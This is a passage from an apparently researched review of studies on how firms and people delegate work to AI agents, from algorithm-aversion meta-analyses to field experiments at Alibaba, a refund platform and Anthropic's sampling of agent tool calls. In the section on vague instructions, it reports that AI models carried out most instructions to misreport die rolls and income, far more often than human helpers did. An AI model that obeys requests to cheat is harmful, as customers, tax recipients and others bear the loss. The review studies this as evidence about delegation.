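Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain when people lean each way, using 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people favor AI only when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need to treat the case as personal. Where both conditions held, the average *d* was 0.27. Otherwise it was −0.50. Qin and colleagues' supplement splits the results into four groups, shown here after the removal of eight outliers:

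| | Little need for personalization | Greater need for personalization |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives examples of work where people favor AI, such as fraud detection and sorting large datasets, and work where they resist it, such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. A refund desk could do both kinds of work. Checking a delivery record against an order is impersonal, but a customer whose wedding dress arrived torn may want a person to listen.

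People unsurprisingly prefer AI when they think it is more capable. It is more informative that they turn against a capable AI when the case feels personal. That result comes from only 14 samples in this version of the analysis, but it held up when Qin and colleagues set the boundaries between groups differently. How analytical or emotional a task was did not predict appreciation of AI.

The two meta-analyses have conflicting results for robots. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to robots were the most negative (−0.83, from only 13 effects). Such conflicts are a reason not to rely heavily on any single subgroup result.

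### Other remedies for aversion

Researchers have tried many remedies for algorithm aversion besides allowing small adjustments. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments and found that the remedies had a small average effect on aversion, reducing it by 0.23 in Hedges' *g* (nearly the same as Cohen's *d*). Changing the setting in which people meet the algorithm worked best (*g* = 0.55). The most promising approaches, according to Capogrosso and colleagues, include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective.

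Neither approach improves the algorithm, so although they help when people distrust a good system, they would presumably also make people more comfortable with a bad one. A firm that judges an agent by its popularity with other firms may learn little about rare failures, since most of those firms won't have seen one either.

### What people say they would delegate to an agent

Most of these experiments involve an algorithm that gives a forecast or recommendation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about agents that act. The survey ran from April to July 2026 and asked 289 US adults to imagine that an AI could do a task for them completely, and to say how much of the task they would want the AI to do. It covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area.

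People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. On a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it), answers averaged 2.40 for travel, 1.96 for workplace and professional tasks, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Respondents wanted to hand over an entire workplace task in only 11% of cases.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with almost half a point more desired automation. The same people answered both questions at the same time and may have been giving their overall opinion of the agent twice, so this doesn't show that trust causes delegation. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of that task automated. Expecting to save money was a much weaker predictor, which is one way these respondents probably differ from firms.

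Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy," where the agent does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. The written answers only partly support this. About 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, 66% asked for help or collaboration, and 26% asked for both. Only 9% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule. Some of the others may have taken that right for granted, but the survey doesn't show how many.

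The sample also leans toward people who like AI, with 62% of respondents holding a positive view of it. Wheeler and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and an online survey platform. All of them judged hypothetical agents that they had never seen make a mistake, and the 2015 experiments suggest that trust should be highest under that condition.

### From participants to firms

Few of these participants resemble the people who set refund limits. Many of the studies Qin and colleagues included are about job applicants, patients or customers, who live with a decision but don't choose who makes it. An applicant who dislikes automated interviews doesn't decide whether the employer buys the software, though the employer can lose good candidates because of that dislike. These studies are probably better evidence of how customers and applicants will react than of what managers will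 choose. Experiments with managers and founders test something closer to that choice.

The stakes were also tiny. In the first of the 2015 experiments, relying on their own forecasts instead of the model's cost participants about 40 cents on average. Nobody could lose more than a bonus, so these experiments can't show how people respond to a failure that costs more than all the savings from delegating.

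Participants in the 2015 experiments who chose the model still had to enter their own forecasts, so delegating didn't save them any work. Firms, however, often use agents mainly to save work. In the invented refund figures, letting the agent decide alone cuts the cost per refund from $4.30 to $1.00, a saving that could persuade a manager to delegate even if they disliked the agent a good deal.

People may find it easier to delegate someone else's decisions than their own. In Logg's experiment, 88% of participants preferred the model to another participant's judgment, while 66% preferred it to their own. A manager who considers giving clerks' refund decisions to an agent is closer to choosing between a model and another person's judgment. If the pattern carries over, managers will automate junior employees' decisions more readily than their own, even when the case for automating each is equally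 good.

Nobody in these experiments had to explain a choice to a boss. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research finding that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. A manager who expects that reaction might avoid an agent she privately trusts. But if every competitor uses agents, refusing them may be harder to explain. If she does buy one, employees who had no say in the purchase may still distrust it and override it.

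## Experiments with managers and founders

Founders of small companies often decide for themselves what to hand over to AI. In *Delegating to AI*, Colaiacovo and Koning (2026) surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups. The firms had 16 employees on average, and two thirds sold something that included generative AI, so most of these founders were not very suspicious of the technology.

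### Beliefs about what AI can do

*The Hiring at Top Startups Study (2025)* (Colaiacovo, 2025) set out the plan for the experiment. Founders estimated what percentage of their firm's customer service inquiries AI would handle at least as well as a skilled human. They also imagined the firm in eighteen months and rated, from 0% to 100%, how likely they were to give an inquiry to a human alone, to a human working with AI, and to AI alone.

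The average ratings were 74% for a human working with AI, 42% for a human alone and 39% for AI alone. Founders rated each option separately, so the ratings aren't shares of the work and add up to more than 100%. The highest-rated option is rather vague, because "a human working with AI" could describe an employee who asks an agent for advice on a refund or one who clicks "approve" on refunds the agent has already worked out.

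The survey then randomly gave each founder either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's current performance, all of it accurate, and let them revise their answers. Founders who saw the optimistic information rated AI's ability about 5 percentage points higher than those who saw the pessimistic information, and their willingness to delegate to AI alone was about 4 points higher. If the information worked only by changing beliefs about performance, each additional point in founders' ratings of AI's ability raised their willingness to delegate by roughly 0.8 points. This effect is strong, but the estimate is rough and comes from a small sample.

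Founders' beliefs about AI's performance explained only a minority of the differences in their willingness to delegate to it. Those who thought AI could match a skilled human on about half of inquiries still varied widely in how willing they were to let it work alone. Colaiacovo and Koning conclude that believing AI can do a task is different from wanting to delegate it.

That is probably right, but the survey may exaggerate the gap. Few people have a precise answer to a question on a scale from 0% to 100%, so some of the unexplained variation must be noise. Some may also come from beliefs the survey didn't measure. The performance question covers how often AI does as well as a human, but not how badly it does the rest of the time. Two founders could give the same percentage and reasonably make different choices if one expects an occasional clumsy reply and the other expects the agent to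 promise a customer $50,000.

The founders who answered may also be unusual. Colaiacovo planned to contact about 10,000 people and noted that a 5% response rate would produce 500 participants, but the paper has 199.

Most large firms have several layers of managers between the executives who buy AI and the people who use it. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,995 people in the US and UK who supervised at least one employee. Each watched one of three videos about two minutes long. One summarized research on how AI raises productivity, another summarized evidence that it displaces workers, and the control gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then answered questions about their plans for AI and for staff.

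The productivity video had no detectable effect on average, and Merritt and colleagues can rule out an average effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Most of the managers needed little persuading, since before watching, about 70% expected their team to use more AI over the next year and nearly 75% said their team already used it at least a few times a week. Among managers whose teams used AI less often, the video increased willingness to argue for it by about 0.2 standard deviations.

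The founders, by contrast, responded to information about performance. They read about one particular task, and such specific information may be more useful than general claims about productivity to someone deciding whether to delegate that task. A manager who already thinks AI is productive may still not know how often an agent wrongly refuses a refund.

### Concern about staff

The video about displacement had a much larger effect, lowering managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations and their willingness to argue for it by 0.44. About two thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with about half of the control group.

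The video led managers to pull back on AI and hiring together, which Merritt and colleagues describe as a general retrenchment. It lowered hiring plans by about 0.2 standard deviations and had essentially no effect on managers' willingness to argue for hiring or against layoffs, so they do not seem to have been protecting their staff. If they had seen AI mainly as a cheap replacement for people, the video should have made AI more attractive to them. Managers who had been planning to hire pulled back the most from AI.

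Merritt and colleagues estimate that nearly 40% of the fall in intended adoption came from managers thinking less of AI's benefits, and about another 30% from their seeing greater risks. These beliefs explain little of the fall in hiring plans. The breakdown is weak evidence about motives because managers reported their beliefs and plans in the same sitting, just after the video, so a gloomy mood could have affected all their answers.

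News about job losses can make managers more reluctant to adopt AI, but it is less clear that loyalty to their staff is the reason. The experiment's questions were about AI use in general, and a manager could buy more AI and still require approval for every action. The results therefore provide little evidence about which decisions managers would let an agent make alone.

### Plans and what firms do

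Both experiments measured what people said they would do, and nobody deployed an agent or moved an employee to other work as a result. Merritt and colleagues say the next task is to find out whether the intentions lead to real decisions. The effect of a two-minute video may fade within days, although managers who hear about job losses every week could stay cautious for longer.

A manager's reluctance can matter even if executives want more AI, because managers often have real authority over how their teams work. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment by Atkin and colleagues (2017) in Pakistani soccer-ball factories, where workers resisted a cost-saving technology by misinforming the owners about it. Few factories adopted it despite its clear benefits. A team leader who dislikes an AI agent that handles refunds could similarly report that it needs close supervision, and head office might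 have no easy way to check.

Leadership also seems to matter. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) reports that, in a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees, those who said their organization had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. The direction of causation is uncertain, since frequent users may be more likely to notice that a strategy exists.

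Founders in Colaiacovo and Koning's study whose firms used AI also estimated how many more employees they would need to produce the same output without it. The average was 55%, the median was 17%, and the most common answer was zero. The average was 91% at firms that had deliberately built AI into their workflows and 24% at firms whose employees used it informally. These figures are guesses, and founders who had just reorganized a firm around AI had reason to think it was worth the trouble. Still, the spread suggests that firms with similar access to AI hand over very different amounts of work.

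### Responsibility for an agent's mistakes

Some firms now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organization chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes how carefully managers check an agent's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers and executives in human resources and finance, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organization or workflow chart.

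The experiment covers the 813 managers who returned for a second session and passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Everyone in each field received the same documents, but the author named in the instructions varied at random. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" on their team, or Alex, a human employee.

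Calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no significant difference, on average, to any of the main outcomes. It did seem to matter to managers whose companies already had agents on the chart:

| Outcome | Effect of "AI employee" on all managers | "AI tool" average where agents are on the chart | Effect of "AI employee" where agents are on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
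| Asked for another reviewer | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of their flags that were correct. The fall of 0.07 is about 16% of the starting score. Managers reviewing the human employee's work showed no such fall, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain it.

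This result calls for caution. If 23% of the 813 managers came from companies with agents on the chart, only about 60 of those managers saw each label. The shift in responsibility among them is only borderline significant when compared with the shift among other managers. A sample can also be divided in many ways, and some divisions will show an effect by chance. Wiles and colleagues also divided theirs by AI use, industry and company size and found no similar pattern. This makes it less likely that the result reflects something like general enthusiasm about AI rather than the chart itself, but it doesn't rule out chance.

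The companies also chose whether to put agents on their charts. Those that did were larger on average, and more of their managers used AI every week. The experiment can therefore show how managers at these companies react to a label, but not that changing the chart caused the reaction.

The draft with these figures dates from March 2026 and is marked "preliminary." HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July version with a new subtitle but the same main finding, that the "AI employee" label had little effect on most managers but reduced the errors caught by about 16% where agents are on the organization chart. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of an article by members of the research team, reports an 18% fall in errors found but doesn't mention that the draft found a decline only in a subgroup. The 18% probably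 comes from that subgroup, because the draft's figures imply that its managers caught about 39% of errors under the "AI tool" label and 32% under the "AI employee" label.

If reviewers in the refund example also caught 18% fewer errors, review would pay for itself only when an error cost more than about $183, up from $150.

### Asking someone else to check

Wiles interprets the extra requests for another reviewer as avoiding responsibility, telling HCAMag that the managers were "kicking it down the road," but the experiment's design allows a kinder interpretation. Managers earned a bonus for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and paid a penalty if they requested one after catching most of them. Where agents were on the chart, managers reviewing ALEX-3's work checked it less well than those reviewing the AI tool's work, but they were more likely to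 ask for help when they needed it. They chose correctly whether to request another review about 17 percentage points more often.

Whether the firm then makes more errors depends on the other reviewer, who may also assume that somebody else has done the checking. Each extra review costs the firm money. When managers could request one for free, 98% of the comparison group did, so a firm that offers free second opinions should expect to pay for many of them.

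In The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles explains the weaker checking by suggesting that managers may feel an AI employee's mistakes are the fault of the technical team or of the executives who wanted AI employees. In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, a manager at a company with an agent named Kevin describes people asking why Kevin made a mistake. Wiles also suggested to HCAMag that managers assume their organization wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. That would be misplaced trust more than a wish to avoid blame, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

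Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. This seems sensible, but the experiment didn't test it, and it could make managers too cautious. A manager who takes the blame for an agent's disasters but gets little credit for its savings has a reason to refuse even a good agent, or to insist on approving everything it does. Managers who can blame the agent may instead accept risks that are bad for the firm. None of these experiments varied how much blame a manager would face, so the size of either effect is unknown.

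What evidence there is mostly suggests that managers don't delegate more when an agent can take the blame. Among managers told about an AI tool, about 41% recommended giving AI at least some authority to decide without human intervention. Calling the AI an employee did not significantly change that share, even where agents were on the organization chart and managers felt less responsible. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who include members of the same team, add that the label didn't meaningfully raise managers' intention to adopt AI. They also list an erosion of trust among its effects, but in the March draft the evidence on trust is a correlation from the survey, and the experiment found no effect on managers' worries about their own jobs.

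### Vague instructions

An agent can also let people get something dishonest done without asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025) with members of the US public, who watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. The researchers paid one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, so participants could earn more by lying.

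When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

| How people instructed the program | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

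Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating. Turning a dial toward profit feels better than writing "if the roll is 3, report 6." Similarly, a manager might tell an AI refund agent to cut costs without ever telling it to reject valid claims. The 15% figure may overstate the problem, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from full accuracy counted as at least partly dishonest.

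In another experiment, people could report the die rolls themselves or delegate the task. About half delegated whichever method of instruction they were offered, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when they could be vague about what they wanted. Along with the result on AI employees, this suggests that the chance to avoid blame affects how people instruct and check an agent more than whether they use one. This conclusion is tentative because the die-roll participants were not managers and could gain at most 60 cents.

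Köbis and colleagues also had people write plain-English instructions for human helpers and for AI models. In the die-roll task, people asked for about as much cheating from the models as from the humans. In a second task, which involved reporting income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked for slightly more cheating from the models. On average, they wanted the models to declare 83% of the income and the human helpers to declare 85%.

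The larger difference was in how often the helpers obeyed. Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more by complying. The AI models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. A firm that replaces its refund clerks with an agent could therefore lose the unwritten safeguard that some clerks would refuse to cheat customers.

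The study tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all old by now, so these rates may not apply to current agents. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating most. A firm could add such a ban automatically, but it would have to anticipate each kind of cheating, because a general reminder about honesty worked less well. Managers may have more reason for caution than the participants did, because delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, as Köbis and colleagues point out.

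## Field studies of automation and of human overrides

Field studies record what organizations and their staff did with real work, which the experiments with managers could not show. Few so far involve AI agents. Most cover machinery or predictive software that could forecast a number or recommend an answer but not carry out a series of steps by itself. Only some of this older work applies to agents.

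### Why AT&T took decades to replace its operators

Operators connected early telephone calls by hand. Mechanical switching, which connected calls automatically, dates from 1889. AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and replaced its last operators only in 1978, on an island off California. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) tried to explain why the change took so long.

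AT&T had capital, capable managers and its own equipment factories. It was already testing automatic switches in the 1900s, when, according to its records, manual switching was running into limits. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the country, and operators made up more than half of its workforce, so automation could save a lot of labor.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early delay to the many other activities that depended on the operators. AT&T had built its equipment, prices, billing, accounting and customer relations around manual switching, and it had to change many of them before automatic switching was worthwhile. A refund desk may have the same problem on a smaller scale. If clerks also warn the warehouse about faulty batches, a firm that automates only the refund decision loses those warnings unless it finds another way to get them.

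The slow spread after 1919 had more to do with market size. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, from about 5,000 pairs in a town with 100 telephones to about 5 billion in a city with 100,000. Automatic switching kept costs from rising so steeply in large markets, but small towns gained little from it. Automatic switching reached small towns as the technology improved and the towns grew.

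This evidence comes from one company, AT&T, which was a regulated monopoly for most of the period and so might have had little reason to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this explains the delay, because AT&T could use investments such as new switches to justify higher rates. Market size seems a weaker obstacle for AI agents, since a firm doesn't have to install new machinery in every town. The dependence of one task on many others probably matters as much for agents as it did for AT&T, and would slow them least in work that stands alone.

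### Workers who misinformed their employers

In soccer-ball factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, workers misinformed owners about a cost-saving technology, apparently because of how the firms paid them. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a cutting technique that wasted less of the main raw material, and they gave the technique to a random selection of manufacturers (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*). It reduced unit costs by about 2%, according to an IGC policy brief on the experiment (*Organisational barriers to technology adoption*). Few firms were using it after 15 months.

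Most of the factories paid cutters and printers by the piece. The workers gained nothing from saving material, and the new technique slowed them down at first, so they stood to lose money.

To test this explanation, Atkin and colleagues offered one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they knew how to use the technique. Adoption rose significantly. The payment was small for the firm, so incentives seem to have been a large part of the problem. But the demonstration also let the owner see the technique working, which may explain some of the effect.

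Other explanations had less support. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the research, reports no relationship between adoption and worker or manager ability, firm size or product quality. Only one firm adopted the technique without receiving it from the researchers, and it paid an hourly wage, according to Marketplace's *We don't hate change, sometimes change hates us* (2014). This is consistent with the explanation based on how workers are paid, but a single firm is weak evidence.

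Staff who work beside an AI agent have a similar reason to disparage it if they earn less when it handles a case. If someone reads them, the agent's logs give the firm a second source of information, which the owners in Sialkot lacked.

### Why firms keep a right to override

Once software makes recommendations, a firm has to decide whether staff may override them. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) write in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* that most firms allow this because managers may have information that the software lacks. A merchant at a car-parts retailer, for example, may have heard that a local garage is closing. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Zalando, a large European online retailer, where algorithms price the vast majority of products but managers monitor the prices and can override them.

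Staff can also catch mistakes that are obvious to anyone who looks, such as two failures of automatic pricing that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe in *Believing in Analytics*. In one, software that tracked competitors' prices listed a textbook at $23 million. In the other, thousands of products went on sale for a penny, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000.

These two purposes call for different evidence. A right to override can make ordinary decisions slightly worse and still be worth keeping because it prevents disasters. Suppose staff lose a vendor £1,000 a year by changing good prices, but also remove a 2% yearly chance of a £100,000 mistake, which saves an expected £2,000 a year. Most such vendors would have no £100,000 mistake to prevent during a study of a few months, so their results would show only the money lost by changing good prices.

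### Outcomes that nobody sees

A firm usually sees only the outcome of the option it chose. If a manager turns down an applicant a test recommended, nobody finds out how well that applicant would have done. If an agent refuses a refund, the firm may never learn whether the customer was telling the truth. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

Comparing error rates with and without overrides can make good overrides look bad. Suppose an agent recommends answers to 1,000 refund claims and staff override 100 of them. Staff get 10 of those 100 wrong, while 20 of the other 900 answers are wrong, so the error rate is 10% with an override and about 2% without. But staff may have overridden the agent on the hardest claims. If the agent would have got 25 of those 100 wrong, the overrides reduced errors by 15. The firm's records don't include those 25 errors because the agent's answers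 were never used.

The same problem can make an agent look better than it is. A firm that lets an agent reject claims will hear about some of its mistakes from customers who complain, but not from customers who give up. The clearest remedy is to choose at random which cases staff may override, then compare the totals for the two groups. Where that is impossible, researchers need another comparison.

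### Hiring tests and managers' exceptions

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test scored applicants, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The 131 workplaces in the study introduced the test at different times, so the researchers could compare workplaces that already had it with those that didn't yet. Testing made new hires stay in the job about 15% longer, according to ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*.

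Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who faced similar pools of applicants and found that those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse workers on average. If managers were overruling the test because they knew something useful, their workers should have been better, so Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often do it because of bias or poor judgment.

This comparison doesn't require outcomes for rejected applicants, but it isn't as good as randomizing which managers can override the test. A manager can seem to ignore the test when the top-scoring applicants have taken other jobs, and this may be most common at unpleasant workplaces where people soon leave. Length of stay is also an incomplete measure of a good hire. Even if the conclusion is right for the average exception, a firm that banned exceptions would lose the good ones too.

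The result should carry over best to agents that handle many similar cases, where a manager's hunch adds little. It is a weaker guide to unusual cases, because low-skilled hiring involves few of them.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed past cases from Stanford's hospital system. Their answers didn't affect any patient's treatment, but were about as accurate as the original diagnoses.

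Everyone saw the chest X-ray. They also saw, at random, an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each condition but had no access to the clinical history.

Agarwal and colleagues needed a correct answer for every patient, so they had five experienced chest specialists assess all 324 cases and used the average of their assessments as the standard. Hospital records were unsuitable because doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Using the specialists solves this selection problem, although they may sometimes have made the same mistake.

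The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Even so, radiologists who saw its predictions were no more accurate, on average, than those who didn't, although seeing them narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by about 18%. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses: seeing the AI's prediction improved radiologists' judgments when it indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, and made them worse when the prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated it as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray.

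A hypothetical case shows the effect of the second mistake, double counting. Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients, and a shadow on the X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate to 50%. The AI also reports 50%, based on the same shadow, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. If she counted the shadow twice, at full weight, she would go up to 80%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would end up at about 59%, because underweighting the AI reduces the error from double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

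### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each case to work out whether to leave the decision to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per case and the AI costs nothing.

For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the share of cases that should go to radiologists rises to about half. Most of those should go to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own reading, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees it.

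In the usual approval step, by contrast, the employee sees the agent's recommendation before signing it off. Applying the radiology result to refunds would mean letting the agent decide the claims it is confident about and pass the others to an employee with the evidence but no recommendation. This seems worth testing, but it may not work, because the radiologists had only brief training with this AI, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to generative AI. An agent can explain which facts it relied on, which might help a reviewer avoid counting them twice or might just make the agent more persuasive.

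Agents may also reduce the value of what people know privately. The radiologists had an advantage because they could read a file that the AI couldn't. When an agent has access to a customer's full history, a clerk has less to add, although the clerk may still have heard something on the phone that was never recorded.

When an organization sorts cases by the AI's confidence, no person reviews the ones where the AI is confident but badly wrong. Such failures are rare enough that an experiment with 324 patients could easily contain none.

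### AI that interviews while people decide

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied a firm that let an AI agent handle one stage of its hiring decisions and kept the rest for people. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, was hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. It received about 70,000 applications and randomly assigned applicants who passed a first screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. After the interview, they took a standardized test. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

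The firm's recruiters predicted that the AI would do worse, but it did better:

| Outcome | Effect of the AI interview compared with a human one |
|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% of applicants instead of 8.70%, a rise of 12% |
| Started the job | 18% more applicants |
| Stayed at least a month | 17% more applicants |

These figures count everyone assigned to each kind of interview, including those who got no offer, which avoids the selection problem. Recruiters also seem not to have simply lowered their standards, because the number of people who stayed rose by at least as much as the number of offers. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. They attribute the gain to consistency, since the AI's interviews varied less than those of many different recruiters.

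Another possible explanation is that separating the interviewer from the judge may improve hiring, even when both are human. Recruiters who conducted an interview also judged it, whereas those in the AI group judged an interview they had taken no part in. The experiment had no group that could test this explanation. Recruiters did judge the two groups differently, giving higher interview scores to applicants the AI had interviewed but relying less on those scores and more on the language test.

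Most applicants didn't mind being interviewed by AI, and 78% of those with a choice picked it. About 5% ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, so part of the work moved from interviewing to reviewing.

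*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that the results come from one provider, one labor market and one type of job. Jabarian also took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended. Random assignment makes this tie less worrying than it would be in a study without a comparison group, but independent replication would be valuable.

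### An agent under supervision at Alibaba

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report one of the few field experiments with an agent that does the work itself. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran it in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, its main marketplace. About 6% of the chats were standard enough for the agent. In the treatment group, the agent handled many of these while a worker supervised and could take over. Workers in the control group handled all their chats themselves.

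Chats suitable for the agent were about 17% shorter in the treatment group, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week, but they rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Workers in the treatment group also became slightly faster on the chats they still handled alone, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare. If the two kinds of chat are about equally long, the chats workers handled alone accounted for more of the total time saved.

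Wang and colleagues also matched each of the agent's chats to a similar one that a person had handled from start to finish:

| How the agent's chat went | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Monitoring software passed on a technical problem | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
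| Monitoring software passed on an unhappy customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3 points (borderline) | −0.52 |

Workers repaired technical failures well, though this took longer than handling the whole chat themselves. They did badly with customers who were already angry, replying more slowly, writing less and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think earlier handovers would have helped, because by the time workers took over these chats, they saw little hope of rescuing them.

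That is plausible, but selection is a problem again, because the study randomized which workers had the agent but not which chats went wrong. Some customers whom the software flagged as unhappy would have been unhappy with a human too, and matching on factors such as customer history and problem type can't fully identify them. Workers may also have stepped in early mainly where they saw an easy fix. The table therefore probably overstates the benefit of stepping in early.

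Alibaba paid workers for each chat suitable for the agent, even when the agent handled it. Unlike the cutters in Sialkot, they lost no pay by using the technology. But paying per chat gives workers little reason to spend a long time on a difficult customer.

Alibaba gave the agent to all its service workers the day after the experiment ended, so it had presumably decided to do so before anyone could fully analyze the results, including the fall in ratings. The agent is old by current standards, and a newer one might need less human help. But it may still be hard to judge when to bring in a person, because a customer's anger is easiest to detect when it is already hard to calm.

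### An agent that decides refunds

In *When AI Decides*, Wu, Fang and colleagues tested an AI agent with authority to offer refunds, in a study of nearly one million customers of a large e-commerce platform. For one group, the agent assessed the evidence for a complaint and offered a partial refund that let the customer keep the product. The other group still had to return the product for a full refund.

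The platform paid out more in refunds under the AI policy, but it spent less on processing returns and customers went on to buy more, so overall profit rose. This is good evidence that the policy as a whole raised profit, but weaker evidence about delegating to an AI, because the experiment changed both the deal and who offered it. Customers may have liked keeping the product, and employees offering the same deal might have pleased them just as much, though at a higher labor cost.

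Wu and colleagues also found signs that customers acted strategically. If customers learn which complaints the agent accepts, payouts could keep rising after an experiment ends. The product's price limits the loss on any one refund, so the serious danger is that many customers discover the same weakness at once.

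## How much autonomy usage logs and surveys show

Each field experiment followed one company's agent. Usage logs and surveys cover many more organizations in less detail. AI companies can see much of what their customers' agents do, and governments, regulators and universities survey firms about how they use AI. Logs record behavior but rarely the reasons for it. Surveys can cover reasons and rules, but the executive who answers may not know how the firm's agents work day to day.

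### A million actions by agents

For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service that connects other companies' software to its models. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. Anthropic used its model Claude to assess each call in context for how risky it was, how independently the agent was acting and whether a person seemed to be involved.

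About 80% of the calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic checked a selection by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a case as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled cases as having involvement when there was none. For example, an agent may be screening a message written by someone who isn't directing it. Claude could also miss human involvement, because a company may review its agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

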